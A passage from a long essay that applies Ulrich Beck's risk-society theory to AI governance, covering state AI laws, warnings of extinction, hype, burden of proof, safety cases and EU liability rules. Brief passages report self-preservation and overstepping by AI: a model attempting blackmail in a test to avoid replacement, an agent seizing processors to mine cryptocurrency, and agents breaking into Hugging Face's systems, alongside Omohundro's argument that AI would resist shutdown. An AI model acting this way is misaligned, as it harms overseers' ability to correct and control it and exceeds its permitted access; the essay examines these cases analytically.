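Illinois goes further because outside auditors will check the company's work. This will make less difference if the auditors check only whether a company followed its own framework, since a company with an undemanding framework will pass easily.

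None of the three laws takes the decision to release a model away from developers, though legislators have tried. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He objected mainly that the bill singled out large models rather than risky uses, but his veto message opened by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. New York's legislature passed a similar ban in the first version of the RAISE Act, but the amendments that Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated before signing removed it. Beck's argument about investment and jobs explains these retreats fairly well, although they were the choices of elected governors, and others could choose differently.

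All three laws are also late. California's took effect about three years after ChatGPT was released, and the first Illinois audits will come more than five years after.

### AI in the 2026 midterms

Voters had a chance to respond in November 2026, when candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills that people blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. Democrats won both houses of Congress, but people were also voting on many other issues, so the result alone does not show what they wanted done about AI.

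Leading the Future, a campaign group whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised more than 100 million dollars to oppose strict state rules. Anthropic gave 20 million dollars to a group on the other side. This spending may be more revealing than the result, because companies do not spend so much to influence legislatures that have no power over them. But it also means that AI companies helped to pay for both sides of an argument about how far the law should restrain them.

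### Have companies always decided?

An obvious objection to Beck is that companies have always made the decisions about technology. No parliament voted on the light bulb or the assembly line, for example. Beck partly concedes this when he writes that industrial society excluded technical innovation from democratic control "from the outset". But he also writes that power "migrates" from politics to firms, which can't be right if parliament never had that power. His argument makes more sense as a claim that companies decide much as they used to, but their decisions can now affect far more people.

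The history also only partly supports the objection. British railway companies generally needed an act of Parliament to build a line, and Parliament passed more than 250 such acts in 1846 alone. Members voted on routes and land rather than on whether Britain should have railways, but they could still block a line. Until 1996, the American government treated strong encryption software as a munition and decided who could export it.

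Even the secrecy of December 2026 has a precedent. In 1974, IBM researchers designing a cipher for banks and government offices discovered a powerful method of attacking ciphers. The NSA already knew of the method and asked IBM to keep it secret. IBM strengthened its cipher against the attack and said nothing about it for almost twenty years, even after academics rediscovered it. A company and an intelligence agency were deciding together what the public should know about cryptography long before AI could contribute to the field.

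In 1974, however, the agency knew more than the company. In 2026, two private firms told the NSA that some of the codes it relies on were unsafe. Unless the agency had already known and kept quiet, this would be a more important shift of power than the freedom to launch a product without a vote, because a government that depends on companies to tell it about a danger will find it hard to overrule them on how to handle it.

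Power would clearly have shifted from companies to public authorities if an authority stopped a company from releasing a model it wanted to release, and the company obeyed. This happened on a small scale in March 2023, when Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. ChatGPT was unavailable there for about four weeks, until OpenAI had made changes. The authority acted under privacy law rather than because the model was dangerous, but it showed that a regulator with an enforceable law can interrupt a service that millions of people want. The cryptography case did not test this, because the NSA publicly called for a faster switch to the new standards, which the companies also wanted.

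## Staged catastrophe and the charge of AI hype

Most people who heard about the weaknesses in cryptography in December 2026 could not check them and had to rely on an announcement. Beck thinks people usually learn of modern dangers this way. He calls the public presentation of an expected catastrophe "staging" and argues that a danger has no political force until somebody stages it.

### Risk as anticipation

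In his 2006 lecture, Beck defines risk as "the anticipation of catastrophe". A terrorist attack that has happened is a catastrophe, and the risk is now that another will follow. People cannot observe a future event, so they learn of it through scenarios, graphs and news reports. When Beck reworked the lecture as *Risk Society’s ‘Cosmopolitan Moment’* (2008), he added "staging" to the list of things he says risks depend on, and without which they "are nothing at all".

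One of his examples is the restriction on liquids in aircraft cabins. In August 2006, British police arrested a group suspected of planning to blow up airliners with liquid explosives. No aircraft exploded, but three months later the European Union limited the liquids passengers could carry on board, and passengers put up with the limit.

This definition differs from the one Beck mostly used in 1986, when "risk" meant radioactivity and toxins. CFCs were drifting into the stratosphere long before Rowland and Molina described the danger in 1974, but under his later definition there was no risk until they did. "Nothing at all" is plainly wrong about the damage but reasonable as a claim about politics, since no government would have restricted CFCs to prevent damage nobody had described.

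### Gore's slides and Powell's vial

Staging does not mean faking. In *World at Risk*, Beck writes that climate change is "virtual" for most voters, who know of it only through scientists, politicians and the media, but that this does not make it untrue. He credits it with helping to decide Australia's 2007 election, and marvels that Al Gore won a Nobel Prize for a slide show. (Australians were also angry about new labour laws, so he may give the climate too much credit.)

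Staging does not make a claim true either. In February 2003, US Secretary of State Colin Powell held up a small vial at the United Nations to show how small an amount of anthrax could do great harm, and argued that Iraq was hiding biological weapons. Inspectors found no stockpiles after the invasion. Gore and Powell both used visual aids to make an unseen danger vivid, and an audience could not have told from the performances which of them was right.

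Beck calls the definition of risk "a power game", in which governments and large companies have the advantage. Powell could address the Security Council on live television, while the people in greatest danger often have no audience. But weaker groups sometimes succeed. Beck describes how a small German environmental group publicized the dangers of a planned nuclear plant in Bulgaria until two large banks withdrew their funding.

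Officials can stage safety too. Beck mentions ministers who jump into rivers or feed their children hamburgers to prove that nothing is wrong. In May 1990, during the BSE scare, the British agriculture minister John Gummer offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of the cameras.

### Scaremongering and cover-up

Gummer's burger became a lasting embarrassment because the danger turned out to be real. Giddens thinks officials who face a manufactured risk may be accused of scaremongering if they warn people, or later of a cover-up if they reassure them.

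| What officials do | The danger was real | The danger was slight |
|---|---|---|
| Warn | People take precautions. If these work, little happens, and officials look like scaremongers | Little happens, and officials look like scaremongers |
| Reassure | People suffer harm, and officials face accusations of a cover-up | Little happens, and hardly anyone remembers the reassurance |

The two outcomes in the top row can look identical. Giddens's example is AIDS. If a frightening campaign persuades people to change their sexual behaviour and the disease spreads less than experts predicted, people will ask why the government scared everyone.

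When people take effective precautions against a danger, the absence of a disaster afterwards is only weak evidence that the danger was not real. Suppose there is an even chance that a danger is real, and that a real danger leads to disaster nine times in ten without precautions but only one time in ten with them. If people take precautions and nothing happens, the chance that the danger was real falls only from 50 to 47 per cent. If they take none and nothing happens, it falls to 9 per cent.

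To judge whether a warning was exaggerated, it helps to look at people who ignored it. Before the year 2000, governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars correcting software that might have misread the date. Very little went wrong, but the same was true in countries that had prepared much less, such as Italy, which suggests that some of the spending was unnecessary. The comparison is imperfect, because those countries also used software that companies elsewhere had repaired.

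BSE does not fit neatly into the table. Giddens wrote that humans might turn out not to be affected, although the British government had announced in 1996 that BSE was probably linked to a fatal human disease. The disease has killed 178 people in Britain. That death toll makes the reassurances look terrible, but it is far below the worst forecasts of the 1990s, perhaps partly because the government had banned the riskiest offal from food in 1989.

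Giddens concludes that we cannot know beforehand when we are scaremongering. That is true only if the outcome decides whether a warning was scaremongering. A forecaster who honestly gives a disaster a 10 per cent chance has not misled anyone if it doesn't happen, as should be the case nine times in ten. It is better to call people scaremongers when they claim more than their evidence supports, because others can judge that at the time.

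### Twenty-two words

The best-known staging of AI catastrophe is a 22-word sentence that the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published in May 2023. The heads of three leading laboratories signed it, along with Hinton and Bengio. They called for the world to make reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" a priority, but gave no probability, evidence or explanation of how extinction might happen. People who disagreed about all three could therefore sign, and the statement's persuasiveness depended on the signatories' reputations.

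Governments did pay attention. According to *Big bang, low bar*, existential risk from AI came up in the White House, 10 Downing Street and the European Parliament before Britain held its AI Safety Summit that November. But Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public mobilization, because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and cannot picture themselves in such a scenario. Drawing on earlier evidence and a test of messages on 1,063 people, they conclude that concern rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. This counts against Beck's expectation that the largest anticipated catastrophes would have the greatest power to mobilize.

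Later warnings were more demanding. In October 2025, Hinton and Bengio signed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people) until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. The heads of the leading laboratories did not sign. In 2026, employees of those laboratories asked for ways to slow AI research, and the four biggest companies endorsed slower development. A real slowdown would require a large sacrifice from a chief executive, while signing the 2023 sentence required almost none.

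### Warnings as advertising

Critics of the 2023 statement suspected that it was a sales pitch, reasoning that a product that might end the world must be extraordinarily powerful, and that powerful products attract investors. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna called such talk "end-of-humanity hype".

OpenAI has given critics some reason to suspect hype. In February 2019, it withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because people might use it to produce deceptive text. The decision brought wide publicity to a model few people would otherwise have heard of. Nine months later, OpenAI released the full model, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

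But warnings don't explain the AI boom well. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation: ChatGPT attracted the investment, and the investment made people worry more about extinction. The dates fit, because Microsoft announced a large new investment in OpenAI in January 2023, four months before the statement.

People can also hype AI without warning of its dangers. *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) mocks visions of AI as a substance that dissolves every human institution and leaves only progress. It quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who called AI "our alchemy, our Philosopher's Stone". Andreessen dismisses the fear of extinction, and his firm has funded opposition to strict rules on AI. His example suggests that frightening people is not the best way to sell AI.

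### Rules that keep rivals out

The charge of self-interest is more plausible when it concerns regulation. A licence that cost ten million dollars would be a nuisance for OpenAI but could put a start-up out of business. Two weeks before the 2023 statement, Altman told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable AI models. That October, the computer scientist Andrew Ng accused large companies of stoking fear of extinction to avoid competing with free, openly available models.

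The companies' later actions do not fit this theory very well. OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024. In May 2025, when a senator asked Altman about requiring government approval in advance, as critics said Europe did, he said it would be "disastrous". The state laws that eventually passed impose their main duties on the incumbents, not on small rivals.

The companies fought many of the proposed rules, which suggests they were not using fear to obtain protective regulation, since a company doing so should have welcomed more of them. Their opposition also casts doubt on whether they sincerely feared extinction. Their behaviour looks more like that of ordinary businesses, which favour regulation in general but object to most particular examples. Anthropic is a partial exception, since it cautiously supported the final version of SB 1047 and later backed SB 53.

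### Hoes and Gilardi's experiments

In June 2023, the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. They worried that attention to extinction leaves less for harms such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested whether this happens, using three online experiments run between February and June 2024. The first recruited 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

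Three groups of participants read five headlines with short introductions, about either existential threats, immediate harms or AI's benefits, while a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how much each would matter.

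The table gives the effect of reading about existential threats, compared with reading nothing.

| What people rated | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28, clear | +0.25, clear |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18, clear | +0.12, unclear |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | +0.36, unclear | +0.07, unclear |
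| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, unclear |

"Clear" means the result remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses at once. The headlines made people take existential threats somewhat more seriously. Only the result in the last row offers any support for the distraction claim, and it narrowly missed significance in the second experiment and did not recur in the third. In every group, people still thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

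Gilardi told the University of Zurich that public debate should not be "either-or". The experiments support him about individuals, at least just after they have read five headlines. But a person can rate two dangers highly without choosing between them, whereas ministers have limited time and research funders have limited money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point, and cites work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can hide harms that researchers have already documented.

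There is less evidence about institutions. Critics had some grounds to complain about the Bletchley Park summit, which concentrated on the most advanced models. But in autumn 2025 California enacted laws on both catastrophic risk and existing harms. SB 53 deals with the former, and a second law requires companion chatbots to have safeguards against encouraging suicide.

### Could anything refute the warnings?

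Another complaint is that no observation could count against a warning of extinction. If AI has not killed everyone by 2030, those who issued the warning can say that it still will, or that their warning worked. Waiting for proof is not an option either because, as Beck says of global risks generally, we cannot rely on trial and error when the error could be final.

The complaint is fair when a warning has no date and no mechanism, like the sentence of 2023. But the arguments behind the warnings also lead to predictions that people can check before any catastrophe happens. In 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems with very different goals would tend to acquire resources and resist being switched off, because both help with almost any goal. It would have counted against his argument if capable agents had never done this, but Alibaba's agent ROME took over processors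 to mine cryptocurrency, and in a test, Claude Opus 4 tried blackmail to avoid being replaced.

These cases support only part of the argument. An agent that misuses some processors is far less capable than one that could defeat every attempt to stop it, and a test designed to provoke blackmail is weak evidence of how often it would happen elsewhere. Still, critics who call the whole position irrefutable ignore predictions that could easily have failed.

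### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor offer the best alternative to the warnings because they explain why a very powerful technology might remain under control. Their comparison with electricity in *AI as Normal Technology* suggests that a "normal" technology can still be important. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, notes that they were answering AI's boosters as well as its doomers.

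They begin by distinguishing invention, innovation and diffusion. Researchers invent a language model, a company turns it into a product such as a code editor, and people slowly learn to use it and reorganize their work. Narayanan stresses the gap between models and products, a gap that tests of models do not measure. Factories needed about forty years to get the full benefit of electric motors, because they first had to change their buildings and working methods. Medicine may be similar. According to Prospect, the Mayo Clinic uses more than 250 AI models but has 55 per cent more radiologists than when Hinton said hospitals should stop training them.

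Slow diffusion matters for safety because a hospital or power company normally gives a system control of something important only after it has proved reliable on less important tasks. A system with dangerous goals would probably fail early, while the damage was small. Companies can also monitor a system and restrict what it may do, even if they cannot guarantee that it has the right values. Narayanan and Kapoor also call superintelligence, as people usually imagine it, incoherent. They argue that people gain power from tools and institutions as well as from intelligence, so a more intelligent machine would not automatically overpower people who have their own AI tools.

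They therefore recommend resilience, meaning defences that limit damage whatever its cause. The law review site Jotwell points out that their case against restricting powerful AI does not apply to laws on present harms such as deepfakes.

In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. Interest in their original essay had surged after GPT-5 disappointed many users, and they thought some of the new supporters had misunderstood it. Their thesis is about adoption, so a disappointing model does not confirm it. They also accepted that their view can sound almost tautological. This is honest, but it exposes their thesis to the same complaint as the warnings of catastrophe, that hardly anything could refute it. That November, they co-wrote an article with forecasters who expect AI to surpass people soon. Both sides agreed that nobody had solved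 AI alignment and that AI should not yet control critical systems.

The events of 2026 weakened parts of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. The agents that attacked Hugging Face broke into its systems without being given access or gradually earning anyone's trust. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that this was an ordinary security failure and did limited damage. But their argument assumes that companies will restrict and monitor their systems properly, and a leading laboratory had failed to do so.

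The weaknesses in cryptography raise a harder problem, because unreleased models found them and the discovery mattered without any hospital or bank adopting AI. The defence does depend on diffusion, since thousands of organizations have to replace their software. Slow adoption protects people from the dangers of using AI too widely but leaves them exposed when an attacker needs only one capable model and everyone else needs years to respond. The case also supports Narayanan and Kapoor's call for resilience, because moving to stronger cryptography protects people whoever finds the weakness next.

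### Motive and truth

The forum essay *ai is not normal technology* (2026) suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be so, but it is no better as an argument than saying that executives warn of extinction because they profit from it. In both cases, the claim could still be true whatever people's motives for making or believing it.

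When people cannot check a danger themselves, the motive behind a warning affects its strength as evidence. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a danger is real. A company would issue a warning 90 per cent of the time if the danger were real and 80 per cent of the time if it were not. Its warning should raise the estimate only to 11 per cent. An employee would resign over the danger half the time if it were real and 5 per cent of the time if it were not. That resignation should raise the estimate from 10 per cent to 53 per cent.

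A warning is therefore more convincing when whoever gives it stands to lose something by it. In 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI over safety concerns and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep them. Anthropic also gave something up when it delayed training its next model.

What people said in private, or before they had anything to sell, also helps show whether they believe their public claims. Tobacco executives denied in public what their own scientists told them. Altman's record looks different. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI was founded, he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. In an email to Musk that May, later disclosed in a lawsuit between them, he doubted that anyone could stop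 AI development and thought somebody other than Google should get there first.

The email is good evidence that the fear was not invented to sell ChatGPT, and it shows how easily the fear became a reason to compete. Neither point is evidence of how likely extinction is. California's lawsuit against OpenAI may bring out more recent internal records, which could show whether the company's staff describe the dangers to one another as they do to the public.

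## Putting the burden of proof on producers

California's lawsuit may force OpenAI to hand over its internal records, but only after the harm has happened. Beck wanted to put the burden of proof on producers, who would have to supply evidence about their products without waiting for a victim to sue. If victims have to prove what made them ill, every gap in the science protects the producer, who then has little reason to fill it.

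### Beck's proposal

*A política na sociedade de risco*, a Portuguese translation of Beck's 1991 introduction to *Politik in der Risikogesellschaft*, lists several reforms. The main one is to shift the burden of proof, so that companies and scientists have to justify their actions to the public. Beck also wants counter-experts on official committees, and compensation agreements between polluting industries and the people who live near them.

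He argues from rights. Climate & Capitalism's *Ulrich Beck* (2013) quotes an English version of the essay, which describes pollution as "a systematic, legalized violation of fundamental civil rights". If people have a right not to be poisoned, a company that wants to expose them to a chemical ought to show that the chemical is harmless. This argument is convincing for neighbours who gain nothing from a factory and can't avoid its smoke, but less so for a patient who wants a new medicine and would accept some risk.

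Beck names California's environmental laws as a first step. He probably meant Proposition 65, which voters passed in 1986. It requires a business to warn people before exposing them to a listed carcinogen, unless the business can show that the exposure poses no significant risk. In 2018, a Los Angeles judge ruled against coffee sellers over acrylamide, which forms when beans roast, because the companies had not proved that coffee's benefits justified an exception. The state exempted coffee the following year. By then, Californians saw so many of these warnings that they could learn little from them.

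### The Japanese judgments

Beck also holds up Japan as a model, because judges there accepted a statistical link between pollution and disease as proof of causation. He names no case, but he almost certainly means the four big pollution suits of the early 1970s, which Upham describes in *Litigation and Moral Consciousness in Japan* (1976).

| Case | What made people ill | How the judges dealt with proof |
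|---|---|---|
| Toyama, June 1971 | Cadmium from a Mitsui mine | Accepted population statistics that met four conditions |
| Niigata, September 1971 | Mercury from a chemical plant | Made the company prove it was not the source |
| Yokkaichi, July 1972 | Sulphurous smoke from a petrochemical complex | Held six companies jointly liable |
| Kumamoto, March 1973 | Mercury from the Chisso plant at Minamata | Treated the cause as settled |

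*The 1973 Japanese Law for the Compensation of Pollution-Related Health Damage* (Gresser, 1975) gives the legal details. At Toyama, the victims had to show that the discharge came before the disease, that more exposure meant more disease, that cleaner areas had little of it, and that clinical and laboratory results did not contradict the link. At Niigata, the company blamed an earthquake that had spilled chemicals from another site. The court decided that if victims could identify the poison, show how it had reached them, and establish a strong statistical link to the plant, the company had to prove its innocence.

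Beck's summary is therefore too simple, because a correlation alone was not enough. Two of the diseases were so distinctive that the victims mainly had to prove where the poison came from. Only Yokkaichi resembles Beck's usual problem, with many chimneys and common illnesses such as asthma and bronchitis. Twelve plaintiffs sued six of the 13 companies in the complex, which *Has Japan Learned the Lessons of Past Pollution Crises?* lists by name. The plaintiffs showed that sulphur oxide levels in Yokkaichi were four times those elsewhere, and they used wind records, hospital admissions and data on smoking to connect the pollution to their illnesses.

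The court treated the Mitsubishi companies as a unit because they shared managers, shareholders and supplies, so even a company with negligible emissions was liable. It held the other companies liable because they could have foreseen what their own and their neighbours' smoke would do. Meeting official air quality standards was no defence, which is the opposite of what Beck said about acceptable levels in West Germany.

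Companies now faced many lawsuits, and in 1973 parliament passed a compensation law that spared victims of air pollution from proving causation. Victims qualified if they had a listed disease and had lived or worked long enough in a listed area. A charge on emissions paid for most of the compensation. But officials could easily list an area only if it had both heavy pollution and two to three times the natural rate of disease. The district with ten plants described earlier, where cases rose from 100 to 180, would have fallen just short of that disease rate. The government stopped certifying new air pollution patients in 1988.

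Tsuchiya (2003), in *Environmental Law Enforcement and the Restoration of Contaminated Sites in Japan*, adds that Japanese law worked well only when people were obviously and seriously ill. It did much less about poisons in the soil, which may take decades to harm anyone.

### Eight cases for each plant

Under proportional liability, each of the ten plants pays for eight of the 80 extra cases a year. Nobody knows which eight, so each plant pays each of the 180 patients 4.4 per cent (8/180) of full damages.

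If full damages are 100,000 euros, each plant owes 800,000 euros a year. A filter that halves a plant's emissions would save it 400,000 euros a year, so the plant should install one if it costs less than that. The rule's main attraction is that each plant has this incentive whatever the other nine do. Under joint liability, as at Yokkaichi, a patient can collect the whole award from any of the companies. That protects patients when one company goes bankrupt, but it can also make a small plant pay for harm caused by its neighbours' smoke.

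California's supreme court combined proportional liability with a shifted burden of proof in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Pregnant women had taken DES, a drug meant to prevent miscarriage, and some of their daughters later developed cancer. About 200 companies had made the drug, and few daughters could find out whose pills their mothers had taken. The court made each defendant liable in proportion to its share of the market, unless it could prove that it had not made the pills in question.

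### Four different rules

People often confuse four rules that can change independently of one another.

| Rule | What it settles | Example: a weedkiller in drinking water |
|---|---|---|
| Burden of proof | Who loses if the evidence is inconclusive | The maker has to show that the weedkiller did not cause the illness |
| Standard of proof | How strong the evidence has to be | Residents win if the weedkiller is the likely cause, even if it is not the certain one |
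| Strict liability | Whether the victim has to show carelessness | The maker pays however careful it was, but residents still have to prove what made them ill |
| Precautionary principle | Whether authorities may act before the science is settled | The ministry restricts the weedkiller while studies still disagree |

Beck complained that German law on genetic engineering imposed strict liability but left the burden of proof with victims. *Reevaluating the Role of the Tort Liability System in Japan* (2020) describes Japan's standard of proof as formally very high. The supreme court requires a "strong probability" that leaves a reasonable person in no doubt. Judges helped victims mainly by accepting epidemiology as a way to meet that standard, rather than by lowering it.

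The precautionary principle concerns regulating in advance rather than compensating for harm afterwards. Giddens traces it to Germany in the 1980s, when several continental governments acted against acid rain while Britain cited the lack of conclusive evidence as a reason not to.

A law can also shift the burden of proof but allow so many exceptions that it helps few people. Under Germany's Environmental Liability Act of 1990, a court presumes that a plant caused the damage if it could have done so. But the presumption does not apply if the plant operated as its permit required, and it can fail if something else could have caused the damage, which is nearly always the case with bronchitis. *Enforcement of environmental liability in the case of uncertain causality* uses an economic model to show that shifting the burden conditionally in this way cannot ensure the best level of precaution when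 information is imperfect.

### When neither side can prove its case

Suppose a product is harmful with probability *p*, and that it brings a benefit *B* if it is safe and a loss *L* if it is not. The average result of releasing it is (1 − *p*)*B* − *pL*, which is positive only if *p* is below *B*/(*B* + *L*). With a benefit of 1 and a loss of 99, the threshold is 1 per cent.

Now suppose that the best studies show only that *p* lies between 0.1 and 5 per cent. At the lower figure, releasing the product gains 0.9 on average, and at the higher figure it loses 4. If a regulator has to show that *p* is above 1 per cent before banning the product, it fails and the product stays on sale. If the producer instead has to show that *p* is below 1 per cent, it also fails, and the product stays off the market. The evidence is the same in both cases, so the outcome depends on who bears the burden of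 proof.

Taking an average would avoid the problem only if the two sides agreed on how likely each value is, which is usually what they are arguing about. If every value in the range is equally likely, for example, the average is 2.55 per cent, and the product should not go on sale.

The default decided the outcome in the case of the sedative thalidomide. In September 1960, an American company applied to sell the drug, which had been on sale in West Germany since 1957. American law had required evidence of safety before sale since 1938. Frances Kelsey, the official in charge of the application, thought the evidence was poor and kept asking for more. In November 1961, the German manufacturer withdrew thalidomide because it caused severe birth defects. It had harmed roughly 10,000 babies worldwide, very few of them American. Kelsey did not know about the birth defects when she first refused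 the application, but she could refuse it anyway because the company had to convince her that the drug was safe.

The burden of proof also affects how much anyone learns about a product's risks. A company that cannot sell until it has narrowed the range has a reason to pay for studies. If it can keep selling as long as the risks are unknown, it is better off not studying them. This is probably the best argument for Beck's proposal, and it holds even if most new products are safe.

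### A Peruvian farmer's 0.38 per cent

A recent German case tested both proportional liability and how likely a harm must be before a court will act. Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a farmer and mountain guide, lives in Huaraz, Peru, below a lake that melting glaciers are filling. In 2015, he sued the German energy company RWE, which had produced about 0.38 per cent of industrial greenhouse gas emissions. He asked it to pay the same share of the cost of protecting his home from a flood, roughly 17,000 euros.

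The first court dismissed the claim because, according to Ashurst's summary, emissions from all sources mix indistinguishably, so nobody can attribute a particular harm to a particular emitter. The appeal court in Hamm disagreed in May 2025, according to Columbia Law School's *What Lliuya v. RWE Means for Climate Change Loss and Damage Claims*. The court compared RWE's emissions with those of other emitters rather than with the world total, and found its contribution substantial. It also held that RWE could have known of the danger since the mid-1960s and that its permits did not protect it from such claims.

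Lliuya still lost, because the court's experts put the chance of a flood reaching his house within 30 years at 1 per cent. His side wanted to multiply that figure by two to four to allow for a warming climate, but the court said the risk would still be too small. Morgan Lewis' *A German Court Goes Green* (2025) points out that the findings on liability do not bind other courts, since the outcome did not depend on them.

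The court asked whether the flood was likely, not whether it was worth preventing. If 0.38 per cent of the protection costs 17,000 euros, the full protection costs about 4.5 million. Spending that much to remove a 1 per cent risk is worthwhile if the flood would do more than 450 million euros of damage. A flood from the same lake killed about 1,800 people in Huaraz in 1941, so the works may well be worthwhile for the city, even though the risk to one house was not enough to win the case.

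### The risks of caution

Giddens doubts that precaution is a useful general rule. He argues that nobody can reliably weigh an innovation's benefits and dangers in advance, and that societies may often need to be bold. He accepts a narrower version that requires a company to think through a product's whole life before selling it, as he wanted for the Brent Spar.

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein goes further in *Laws of Fear* (2005), arguing that a strong precautionary principle forbids everything, because regulation creates risks too. The law that kept thalidomide out of the United States also made Americans wait years longer than Britons for some beta blockers, a group of heart drugs. Germany's exit from nuclear power, which a commission including Beck endorsed in 2011, is another example. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that the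 exit had caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year, because coal plants replaced much of the lost electricity and polluted the air.

These are good objections to a rule based only on the dangers of new things, but they do not refute the threshold, which already includes what people lose by doing without a product. If a medicine would save many lives, *B* is large and the producer can meet the burden of proof with weaker evidence of safety. Sunstein himself accepts special precautions against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, as long as the downsides of the precautions are also weighed.

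Another objection is that nobody can prove a product safe. That is true if "safe" means that harm is impossible, but a producer can show that a risk is below a stated level. If 300 independent trials produce no failure, one can be about 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is under 1 per cent. This method breaks down when the possible loss is enormous. With a benefit of 1 and a loss of 9,999, the threshold is 0.01 per cent, and showing that the risk is below it with the same confidence would take about 30,000 trials without a failure. Nobody can run even one trial whose failure would be a global catastrophe. The objection is therefore strongest for catastrophic risks, where Beck most wanted to shift the burden.

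### Europe's chemicals law

The European Union has tried something close to Beck's proposal on a large scale. Before 2007, companies had to test new chemicals but could keep selling about 100,000 older ones unless officials found a problem. The REACH regulation then introduced the rule "no data, no market", which requires a company that makes or imports more than a tonne of a substance a year to register it and supply information about its hazards. By the last major deadline in 2018, companies had registered more than 21,000 substances.

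A 2002 study for the German industry federation forecast that, in the worst case, the plans could eliminate 2.35 million jobs in Germany. Nothing like that happened, but lawmakers had weakened the plans before adopting them, so the forecast was never tested exactly.

The data turned out to be patchier than the slogan suggests. In 2018, German government scientists found that about a third of the files they checked on high-volume chemicals did not meet the requirements, but the companies had kept their access to the market. Putting the burden of proof on producers achieves little if nobody checks what they submit. In 2020, the EU raised the share of files that its chemicals agency has to check from 5 to 20 per cent.

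REACH also shifts the burden only partly. For around 60 especially dangerous substances, a company needs permission and has to show either that it can control the risk or that the benefits outweigh it and no suitable alternative exists. To restrict most other chemicals, officials still have to demonstrate an unacceptable risk. Five countries proposed restricting thousands of long-lasting chemicals known as PFAS in early 2023, and the agency was still publishing revisions to the proposal in August 2025. The law also mostly assesses one substance at a time, so each producer can still argue, like Beck's poisoners, that its own dose is harmless.

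### Safety cases and SB 1047

When engineers cannot run thousands of trials, they can make a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain required safety cases for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha explosion killed 167 people in 1988. The operator has to explain what could go wrong and why its precautions would work, and a regulator can reject the explanation.

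Joshua Clymer and colleagues applied the idea to AI in *Safety Cases* (2024). A developer could argue that its system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would stop it, that it would behave well even without controls, or that trustworthy AI advisers judge it to be safe. The first argument is the easiest to test, but developers can no longer make it once their systems become capable enough. The hacking test at OpenAI in July 2026 relied on the second argument, since the agents were capable of attacking other companies and only their isolation was supposed to prevent it.

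Safety cases can also become a formality. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer had prepared a safety case for the Nimrod, but an official inquiry found that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway and missed serious dangers. Someone other than the producer has to look for faults, because a producer that has to argue its product is safe will look for evidence to support that.

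California came close to requiring such an argument from AI developers. Under the first version of SB 1047, in February 2024, a developer that wanted to avoid the bill's strictest duties would have had to certify, under penalty of perjury, that it could reasonably rule out dangerous capabilities in its model. By August, legislators had dropped the perjury clause and asked developers to take "reasonable care" against disasters such as mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage. The state would have had to prove in court that a developer had been careless, which means that much of the burden of proof had returned to the state before Governor Newsom vetoed the bill. State laws passed since require disclosure and, in Illinois, audits, but not proof that a model is safe.

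### Europe's new rules on liability

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022. A text from the Council of the European Union (2024) describes the directive's purpose as setting common rules on disclosure and the burden of proof in fault-based claims. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

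A broader law survived. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) on defective products applies to anything first placed on the market from 9 December 2026, and it expressly includes software. Victims don't have to show that the producer was careless. They still have to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but a court has to presume some of these in certain situations:

| What has happened | What the court presumes |
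|---|---|
| The company fails to disclose relevant evidence after a plausible claim | A defect |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | A defect |
| The product obviously malfunctions in normal use | A defect |
| The product is defective, and the harm is typical of that defect | A causal link |
| Proof is excessively difficult, but a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link, or both |

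The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions. According to DataGuidance, a person suing over an AI system can show that proof is excessively difficult without explaining how the system works. European judges had already begun to ease the burden of proof. Mondaq's *Defective by Design* cites a 2015 case in which the EU's highest court allowed judges to treat a pacemaker as defective because its model failed unusually often, without proof that the particular device was faulty.

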